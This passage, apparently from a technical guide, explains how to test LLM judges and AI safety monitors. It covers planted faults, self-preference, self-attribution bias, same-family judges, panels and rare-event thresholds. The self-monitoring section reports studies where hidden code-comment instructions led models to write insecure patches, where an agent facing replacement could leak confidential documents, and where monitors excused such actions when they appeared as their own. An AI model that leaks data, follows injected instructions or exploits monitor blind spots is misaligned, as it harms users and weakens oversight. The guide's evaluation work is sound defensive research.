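| Shorter | Refunds until 28 days after travel, less £5. Booking number required. | Pass |
| Exact copy | The original again | Pass |

A change meant to be harmless can easily alter the meaning. For example, the shortened version "Refunds within 28 days of travel" would rule out a claim made two months before the trip, which the policy allows.

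Other kinds of judges need different test cases. If the judge gives marks from 1 to 5, the tester can plant one, two and then three faults and check that the mark falls. If the judge reads a record of an agent's actions, the tester can delete the step in which the agent looked up the travel date and leave the refund in place. The tester can also repair a bad reply, so that the correct verdict changes from fail to pass.

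### Making and checking the cases

Each test case starts from an original that resembles the judge's real material and whose correct verdict is known with confidence. Such originals can be hard to find. Ghafouri had too few suitable agent runs with medication orders, so 32 of the 34 medication-order originals were scripted. The results for wrong doses are therefore weak evidence of how judges assess orders that agents write themselves.

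A program can make simple edits, such as changing a number, and a string comparison can confirm that each edit was made. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) simulated a faulty program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences but silently skipped 20. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 at no cost.

Language models can write more varied faults, but those faults are harder to check, as Ballı had learned from an earlier mistake. A length limit meant for one-word verdicts also applied to the model writing wrong answers in Turkish, and cut many of them off after a few words. One judge then chose the correct answer only 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı came up with an explanation, and an experiment with a different model writing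 the answers seemed to confirm it. The gap disappeared once the limit was fixed. None of the statistics had exposed the problem, so Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating anything.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful procedure for planting errors in medical answers, using 13 types of error such as wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Two models independently judged whether a type suited an answer, since an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a wrong dose. If they agreed that it did, another model planted the error. This model was not given the rubric, so it could not tailor the error to the criteria. A program then checked that nothing else had changed, and a judge model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and left the text fluent. Cases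 that failed these checks got one more attempt.

A planted fault often needs matching edits elsewhere. When changing the dose in an order, Ghafouri also changed it in the agent's final answer, because otherwise a judge could notice the mismatch without knowing the right dose. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test that instead corrupts the reasoning and the final answer of mathematics solutions separately, to find out whether judges check the steps or only the result.

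The tester then has to confirm that each case is a fair test. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, ask three questions about each case: whether the type of edit suits what the judge measures, whether the new text actually makes that edit, and whether the expected verdict follows. New formatting, for example, is irrelevant to a judge of factual accuracy but may matter to a judge of professionalism. Without human review, only 57% of the potential cases from their own tool and 61% of those from an existing tool passed all three checks. These figures are approximate because they come from a panel of AI verdicts, but they suggest that about four in ten cases in an unreviewed test set could be flawed.

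People should therefore review at least a sample. Under the instructions in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), reviewers judge whether a user who saw only the corrupted answer would be misled, and answer "yes", "no" or "borderline". In Farrow and colleagues' study, 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and the two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned four types of error, including overconfidence, which may mislead a patient without changing the treatment. It makes sense to drop borderline cases like these or report them separately.

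The judge should see the versions one at a time, because it may otherwise find the fault just by comparing two nearly identical texts. It should have the same prompt and rubric that it will have in deployment. If its job is to compare answers, it should see each pair in both orders, because position bias can affect its choice.

### Reporting results by type of fault

An average over all faults can hide a serious weakness. Ghafouri's judges caught 84% of the 416 planted faults when they saw the full record. They caught 99% of wrong units and 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but only 49% of cases where the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations judges gave for calling a run safe, and in nine, the judge had noticed that the value was wrong. A rubric that defines "unsafe" more clearly might fix some of these misses.

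Rubrics also explain much of what Farrow and colleagues found. They planted errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, and the most common result on all three was no change in score. On HealthBench, the original scored higher than the faulty copy in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered. A criterion such as "recommends the right drug" is still met when the dose is wrong. If no criterion mentions the dose, even a grader that notices the error cannot deduct points for it.

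Adding criteria for the planted errors helped. With a criterion about invented evidence, the grader caught 91% of the planted cases, but it also flagged many real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Without the harmless half of the test, the new criterion would have looked like an almost complete success.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates much of this work. Some of its tests edit an item so that the correct verdict reverses. Others change the item's layout, paraphrase it, lengthen it, shorten it or repeat it unchanged. Another test generates answers for each level of a marking scale. For agents, one model plans a series of edits to a transcript and another makes them, so that the agent either breaks or satisfies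 the rubric's rules. A person can accept, change or reject each case before it goes to the judge.

The researchers tried four older judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on four benchmarks. PERSUADE consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether models give harmful answers, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges. The layout row averages three tests that changed blank lines, spaces within lines, and indentation.

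| Matching verdicts (%) | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| New layout | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |
| Reversed verdict | not used | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than wording changes do. The averages on PERSUADE and HarmBench fit this, but on FORTRESS paraphrases disturbed judges far more than new layouts did. The PERSUADE results also weaken the conclusion, because judges matched the expected mark less often for exact copies of the essays than for essays with a new layout. Formatting therefore can't explain the low scores there. The judges probably find it hard to hit the exact mark on a six-point scale. HarmBench gives the best evidence for a weakness to formatting,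 with a drop of about 13 points from exact copies to new layouts. A stricter test would compare each judge's verdict on an edited item with its verdict on the original.

The samples are also very small. Each test used ten items, according to the paper, although HarmBench scores such as 93.3% are only possible with a multiple of 15. If a judge gets five of ten items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 19% to 81%. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS at a fraction of the other judges' cost, which is a good reason to try cheap judges but not to assume they are better.

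The agent results have the same problem. Sixteen AgentHarm transcripts contained planted violations. Three judges each gave the correct verdict on 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, did so on 11. The 95% intervals are about 62% to 98% for 14 of 16 and 41% to 89% for 11 of 16, so they overlap widely. Comparing the judges transcript by transcript is more sensitive, since they all read the same ones, but it still can't separate them. The difference would be clearest if Opus 4.5 had missed three violations that another judge caught and caught none that the other missed. But if two equally good judges differed on three transcripts, the same judge would be right on all three a quarter of the time.

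On 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, three judges were each right 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 12 times. Dev and colleagues infer that Opus 4.5 tends to miss subtle violations and that Gemini tends to flag acceptable behaviour. Both are reasonable guesses to test on a larger sample. A tester would need about 70 transcripts per judge, or somewhat fewer if all judges read the same ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 14 versus 11 correct out of 16.

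Human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, but only two of the 16 repaired ones. GPT-4o, which edited the transcripts, was reluctant to write harmful behaviour because of its safety training. Anyone who builds tests for a safety judge may have the same problem, and without review, the "violations" could be harmless.

### Testing judges in other languages

Reference labels are scarce outside English, so automatic edits are especially useful there. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good answers each in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili and damaged them in five ways: cutting the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and padding with repeated sentences. The judge, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), had to choose between each original and its damaged copy.

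| | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the original, ties excluded | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 63.0% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Preferred the padded copy | 7.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The judge did worst in Swahili, where swapping the answers changed its verdict more than half the time. A team that had tested it only in English would have missed this. The other differences are less certain. The padding figures come from 40 verdicts per language, so 7.5% is three verdicts and 25% is ten. All 40 are based on the same ten answers.

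The same edit may also have different effects in different languages. KC used the same code for all four, including an edit that removes capitalised and name-like words. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so this edit may do little or nothing in those languages. If so, it would be unfair to fault the judge for not noticing a change. Someone who reads the language should check the edited answers before anyone compares scores.

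### Using planted damage in place of human labels

Developers could save most of the cost of human labelling if ranking evaluators on planted damage gave the same order as ranking them on human labels. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether the two rankings agree for automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference. They had language models damage reference texts at six levels, from a paraphrase to severe errors, and ranked the metrics by how closely their scores tracked the level of damage. They then ranked the same metrics by agreement with human ratings and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

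The correlation was above 0.9 for some sets of questions and answers in Czech and Slovak, with a maximum of 0.96. For news summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model did the damage, and for translation from English to Czech it was 0.28 to 0.49. It reached 0.95 for translation from Czech to Ukrainian, but partly because one metric discarded Cyrillic letters, so any method would have ranked it near the bottom. Planted damage can therefore replace human labels on some tasks, but a team needs some human labels to find out whether its task is one of them.

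Ludwick and Hsiao made a similar comparison for AI judges. They ranked 11 models by how often they passed tests of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, and again by how well they matched human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for tests from their own tool, which designs edits for each judge's criterion, but only 0.10 for tests from RAND's tool, which uses a fixed set of edits. With only 11 models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for their tool and −0.5 to 0.7 for RAND's. Ludwick and Hsiao were also testing their own tool against a rival, and they switched off the human review that RAND's tool offers. Still, a low correlation for RAND's tests would not be surprising, because many of them check only that a verdict stays the same, which tests a judge's reliability but not its validity.

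### Cases where the worse answer looks better

Most planted faults make the substance of an answer worse without changing its appearance. A harder test gives the worse answer a superficial advantage, such as more detail, more confident wording or a neater structure. BabelJudge's padded answers are a mild example. In Ghafouri's study, some agents reported an order as done when the record contained no such order, and the judges missed a fifth of these cases.

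If the worse answer in every test pair has an advantage, such as being longer, the set also needs pairs in which the better answer has that advantage. Otherwise, a judge that always picks the shorter answer will score 100%. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, that judge will score 50% overall, and its separate scores of 100% and 0% will reveal its preference.

Hard cases can also show what a good score depends on. Farrow and colleagues graded pairs of correct and false medical answers with very specific rubrics. On the pairs where the false answer was hardest to recognise, the rubrics ranked 79% correctly, counting ties as half. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts, leaving only those that covered broader qualities, this figure fell to 66% and the share of tied scores rose from 4% to 39%.

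The error rate on a set of hard cases does not predict the error rate in ordinary use. Suppose a judge gets 40% of hard cases wrong and 2% of ordinary ones, and one real case in a hundred is hard. Its overall error rate is then about 2.4%. The 40% figure matters more if somebody is trying to mislead the judge, because that person can make hard cases common. If the tester kept only cases that had fooled one judge, the set will be unfairly hard for that judge, as JudgeBench was for GPT-4o.

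### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults include only the kinds of error that testers thought of. Ghafouri looked for errors in 587 unedited runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, and a rule-based checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the test result that would justify that decision. The mix of planted faults may therefore differ from the mix the judge will see in use. If half of all real faults were misreported values, the kind that Ghafouri's judges caught least often, their average catch rate would fall from 84% to about 70%. Testers can reweight the results in this way once they know how common each kind of fault is in real runs, and they can add new kinds to the test as they find them.

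Planted faults are often easier to catch than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in machine-learning papers and asked AI reviewers to find them. Their best system caught more than 70% of contradictions in a paper's main claims. On real papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases. When people read 50 of the planted contradictions, they found that 34% did not fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. Part of the gap has other causes, since most of the withdrawn papers were about mathematics or physics and some of the stated reasons were vague.

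*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap without planting anything. AI judges marked school students' and AI-written solutions to the same mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 29% of the students' solutions but only 13% of the AI-written ones. A second human marker was never that far off on a sample of 50, so the students' work was not inherently ambiguous.

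Faults that look natural can still be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work. Yet about two thirds of the AI's errors were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, while 28% of the students' errors fitted none of the named categories. The result in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) is more encouraging. Models answering questions from contradictory company documents recognised planted and natural contradictions about equally often, but there were only 27 natural ones.

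Finally, a model that edits text may leave traces, such as a favourite phrase, and a judge may react to those instead of the fault. A judge from the same family might also find the faults unusually easy or unusually hard to spot. Only one of these studies checked this directly. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in radiology reports and found no particular bias towards GPT-4.1 when that model had to find them. Ludwick and Hsiao left the model that wrote their tests out of the ranking as a precaution. A tester can also have the same model write both the planted faults and the harmless changes, so that both carry similar traces. A judge that reacts to the traces will then flag the harmless changes too.

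## Checking a model that evaluates its own work

Many AI systems have a model check its own output. A coding agent may review its own patch (a change to a program's code) before submitting it, and an assistant may rate the risk of an action it has just taken. A model that is good at judging work it didn't produce can still fail when judging its own, for two reasons.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over another's. It is justified when the model's output is better. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when it appears to be the model's own than when it appears to come from elsewhere. A difference in quality can't explain this bias, because the action is the same in both cases.

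| | Hold fixed | Change | Sign of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preference | The answer | The model that judges it | The author rates the answer higher than other judges do |
| Self-attribution bias | The judge and the action | Where the action appears in the conversation | The rating improves when the action is in the judge's own turn |

### Measuring self-preference

How often a judge picks its own answer depends on both its bias and the answer's quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then each model ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the eight judges as a group also put its answers clearly first, so the 99.4% figure alone doesn't show extreme favouritism. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked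 its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, yet the other judges placed them even lower.

The researchers therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. If the other seven judges put an answer in fifth place on average and the model that wrote it puts it third, that model's bias is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring rubric barely changed the average. Raw scores would have been misleading. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it marks everything strictly.

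This comparison can't show which judge is wrong. A model may both write detailed answers and rank them highly because it favors detail, and physicians might agree with its ranking. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a trusted score for each answer from the judge's score, which works only if the trusted score is sound.

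Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, if a model is right in 96 of 100 such pairs and prefers its own answer in all 96, plus three of the four where it is wrong, then 96 of its 99 self-preferences (97%) are justified, but it has missed three of its four mistakes.

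Even when a judge wrongly prefers its own answer, the reason may have little to do with who wrote it. A judge that got a question wrong may not know the correct answer, so it could be fooled by anyone's mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's own losing answer with another model's answer that lost to the same rival. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, such as 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on the same set of general questions.

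The control changes the explanation for the wrong verdicts, but not how many there are. If most of these errors come from lack of skill, a different judge of similar ability may make the same ones.

### Self-attribution bias

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this bias. It tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models rated actions for correctness or risk in three formats. In the fresh-context format, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

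In one coding task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated whether the patches were correct. In another, the researchers hid instructions in code comments that led the models to write insecure patches, and asked whether to approve each patch. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails and malware pop-ups. In a tool-use task, an email agent that faced replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

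The models were generally more lenient when the action appeared as their own, though not every model was on every task. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a hidden instruction if the patch appeared as its own work. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in which a model rated its own action as the riskier one were five to ten times rarer. Nothing suggests that these models meant to hide anything (deliberate protection of other models is a separate problem).

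SWE-bench comes with tests that show whether a patch works, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

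The monitor's AUC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working and one failing patch, it put them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, but about 8% and 11% of the time when it rated its own turn. The AUC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Adding two points to every rating would not have changed the order of the patches or the AUC.

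Inflated ratings can also make a system with a fixed threshold accept failing work. Suppose the system accepts any patch rated 7 or higher because that threshold worked well in fresh-context tests. A failing patch that would get a 5 in those tests may get an 8 when the agent reviews its own work, and the system will accept it.

### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. For any one model, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Ratings shifted substantially when the conversation itself made the action look like the model's own.

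In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, so that their choices carried no trace of writing style, and then rate one another's selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, whichever model had made it. This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, but 0.43 points is only 7% of the scale, close to the 5% that half a point represents on theirs.

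Labels can have larger effects on other tasks. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models were more likely to adopt a planted moral view when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment than when it came from another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 percentage points in older models and 5 to 27 in newer ones.

A test that changes only the label saying who wrote the work may therefore miss most of the problem. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a test. Telling Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests that the label alone causes little bias in these models, but they were not rating work they had just done.

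Longer reasoning does not reliably fix the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this effect after applying their control.

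### Running an on-policy test

An on-policy test has a model evaluate output it has just produced, as it would in use. Most validation sets are off-policy, meaning other models or people produced the examples. Khullar and colleagues found that an off-policy test can completely hide self-attribution bias. When they put another model's patches into the monitor's own turn, the AUC stayed at 0.99. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that a follow-up question in the same conversation works as well as a fresh context.

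The paper is unclear about which monitor produced these figures. Its text attributes them to Claude Sonnet 4, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code on-policy and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code off-policy. If the caption is right, the monitor changed as well as the source of the patches. Tests in which each model rated every model's patches provide better evidence, because the inflation occurred mainly when a model rated its own. Fixed examples can still reveal the bias, as they did in the computer-use scenarios, where the actions did not come from the models that rated them.

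To run an on-policy test, a team lets the agent work on realistic tasks with its usual prompt and tools, and saves each conversation. The tasks should be hard enough to produce plenty of failures. Khullar and colleagues chose software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The team then asks for a verdict the same way the deployed system will, for example with a follow-up question in the same conversation. It also asks the same model to judge the same action in a fresh context. The task description, files and rubric should be the same both times, because otherwise missing information could explain a difference between the verdicts.

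The reference labels have to come from outside the model. For code, the team can run tests that the agent did not see and have people check a sample of the patches that pass. For insecure code, the team can plant a harmful instruction and confirm that the patch followed it. It also needs ordinary patches to measure false alarms. Where neither method works, experts can label the saved actions without seeing the model's ratings. Without any labels, comparing the two formats can still reveal a change in leniency, but not which verdict is right.

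Suppose the agent writes 100 faulty patches. It flags 90 of them in a fresh context and 70 when reviewing its own turn. If it flags 22 only in the fresh context and 2 only in its own turn, the difference is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. Using the same patches in both formats makes the comparison more precise than using separate samples. The team should also compare the false-alarm rates.

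Dangerous actions are harder to test this way because a model may rarely take them without prompting. Khullar and colleagues had few naturally occurring cases of severe misbehaviour to study. Their tasks were also short, so it is still unknown how the bias develops when an agent works for a day.

### Judges from the same family

A sibling model, meaning another model from the same developer, isn't judging its own work but may still favor the answer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average gives equal weight to the model that wrote the answer and its sibling. Models also ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than all other judges did. Together, these figures imply that siblings ranked an answer about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, and that the model that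 wrote it ranked it about 1.4 places higher. On average, replacing that model with its sibling as the judge would have removed little of the bias.

Measuring family preference, like measuring self-preference, requires controlling for the quality of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four older open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points compared with the other judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Comparing only how each judge scored its own family and the others would make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, because the Qwen judge gave other families'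 answers 46.0% and the Yi judge gave them 50.1%.

Judges' preference for text from their own family averaged 6.7 points across the four families, more than most gaps between adjacent entries in an AlpacaEval top-ten list. Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

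Related models can also favour one another because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. If a judge and the model it grades choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

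Not every test finds that models favour work from their own family. In *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 each ran as a coding agent, and neither rated its own company's code more favourably. A developer that relies mainly on its own models should still check some verdicts against outside evidence. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* criticises Anthropic on this point, arguing that evaluators from one family may agree because they share assumptions.

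### Fresh context, another model or a panel

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to have the model evaluate the action in a fresh context. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to process the record again, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier processing. The fresh context also has to include enough of the record for the model to judge the action. Leaving out the agent's explanations, as Claude Code's auto mode does, may hide a good reason for an unusual step.

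A fresh context does not give the model new knowledge, so an agent that misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and compared ways of reviewing them. Song scored each method by F1, which is high only when both precision and the catch rate are high. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, so the fresh session had no clear advantage over reviewing once in the original session.

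A different model may catch mistakes that the original model would repeat. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly when the prompt contained a misleading appeal to authority. A second check by a model from the same family raised this to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the same-family checker on three of the four biases tested, but the best outside checker depended on the bias. An outside model may be weaker or unfamiliar with the task, so the team should compare it with the original model, run in a fresh context, on the same labelled actions.

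A panel of models costs more and provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.39. Putting this into the formula for clustered items, with judges in place of items, gives

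9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes.

If judges have a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. On one dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two others, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team needs labels to find the best judge, and without them a panel can still protect it from choosing a poor one. Including one judge from each competing model family also helps balance family preferences, because each competitor then has one judge that may favor it.

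Choosing only the strongest models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so together they count as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of 400 pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models, so a panel's judges need to be accurate as well as independent.

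Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a decision model called Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant changes to a prompt tended to reverse both kinds of judge's verdicts on the same items (correlation 0.95).

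Sending only disputed cases to people therefore misses the errors that judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the human majority. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, almost none of their unanimous verdicts would have differed from it. A team that uses a panel should also have people check a random sample of its unanimous verdicts, and use test results or other direct evidence where they exist.

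## Validating a monitor that looks for rare events

Harmful actions are a tiny share of what most agents do, so a monitor that looks accurate in tests can still send reviewers almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers need about 336 hours to check them all.

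Raising the catch rate hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, precision would still be only 1%, because

real alarms / false alarms = (harmful actions / harmless actions) × (catch rate / false-alarm rate).

With 9,999 harmless actions for each harmful one, half of a monitor's alarms are real only if its catch rate is 9,999 times its false-alarm rate. If it catches 90% of harmful actions, it would have to flag only 0.009% of harmless ones, or about one in 11,000.

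A small test can't confirm a rate that low. On 1,000 harmless actions, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.009% will probably raise no false alarms, but a monitor with ten times that rate will also raise none about 40% of the time. But harmless actions are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. For the same reason, the share of ordinary traffic that a monitor flags gives an upper limit on its false-alarm rate without any labelling.

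### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the team chooses the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. In their study of self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues used the area under the curve that plots this trade-off. That area gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, but a team looking for rare events can only use the far left of the curve, where false alarms are very rare.

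| Catch rate | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At a 1% false-alarm rate | 90% | 75% |
| At a 0.01% false-alarm rate | 20% | 60% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, monitors A and B each raise about 100 false alarms per million actions, but A finds 20 of the 100 harmful actions and B finds 60. A could still have the larger area under its ROC curve, because false-alarm rates up to 0.01% take up only a ten-thousandth of the curve's width.

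A team should therefore start from the number of alarms its reviewers can handle, find the threshold that produces that number on past traffic, and measure the catch rate at that threshold. B would have a 60% catch rate at 160 alarms per million actions. A catch rate means little without the number of alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches all the harm.

How many alarms a team can handle depends on how much work each one creates. In Claude Code's auto mode, most false alarms need no reviewer because the agent finds another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands the decision back to the user. At Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the monitor would block 20 harmless actions in a session after checking about 5,000.

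### Misses among the unflagged actions

Reviewers who look only at alarms never see the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed, and they cannot infer the number of misses from the alarms. If real alarms fall from 90 one month to 45 the next, the agents may have taken half as many harmful actions, or the monitor may have caught half as large a share of them.

Finding the misses means checking unflagged actions, and the ten are hidden among some 990,000. Reviewers who picked actions at random would need about 297,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one, which is about 5,000 hours of work at a minute per check. (This treats ten in 990,000 as a long-run rate. If only that month's actions matter and nobody checks the same one twice, about 256,000 checks are enough.)

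The 297,000 comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the unflagged actions is harmful, one random check finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

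A monitor can miss most harmful actions even if reviewers find none in a large sample of the actions it didn't flag. Suppose a monitor catches 90 harmful actions and leaves 990,000 actions unflagged. Reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 unflagged actions and find no harm. With 95% confidence, the rate of harm among unflagged actions is then below 0.03%, which still allows up to 297 harmful actions. The monitor's catch rate could therefore be as low as 90 / (90 + 297), or 23%.

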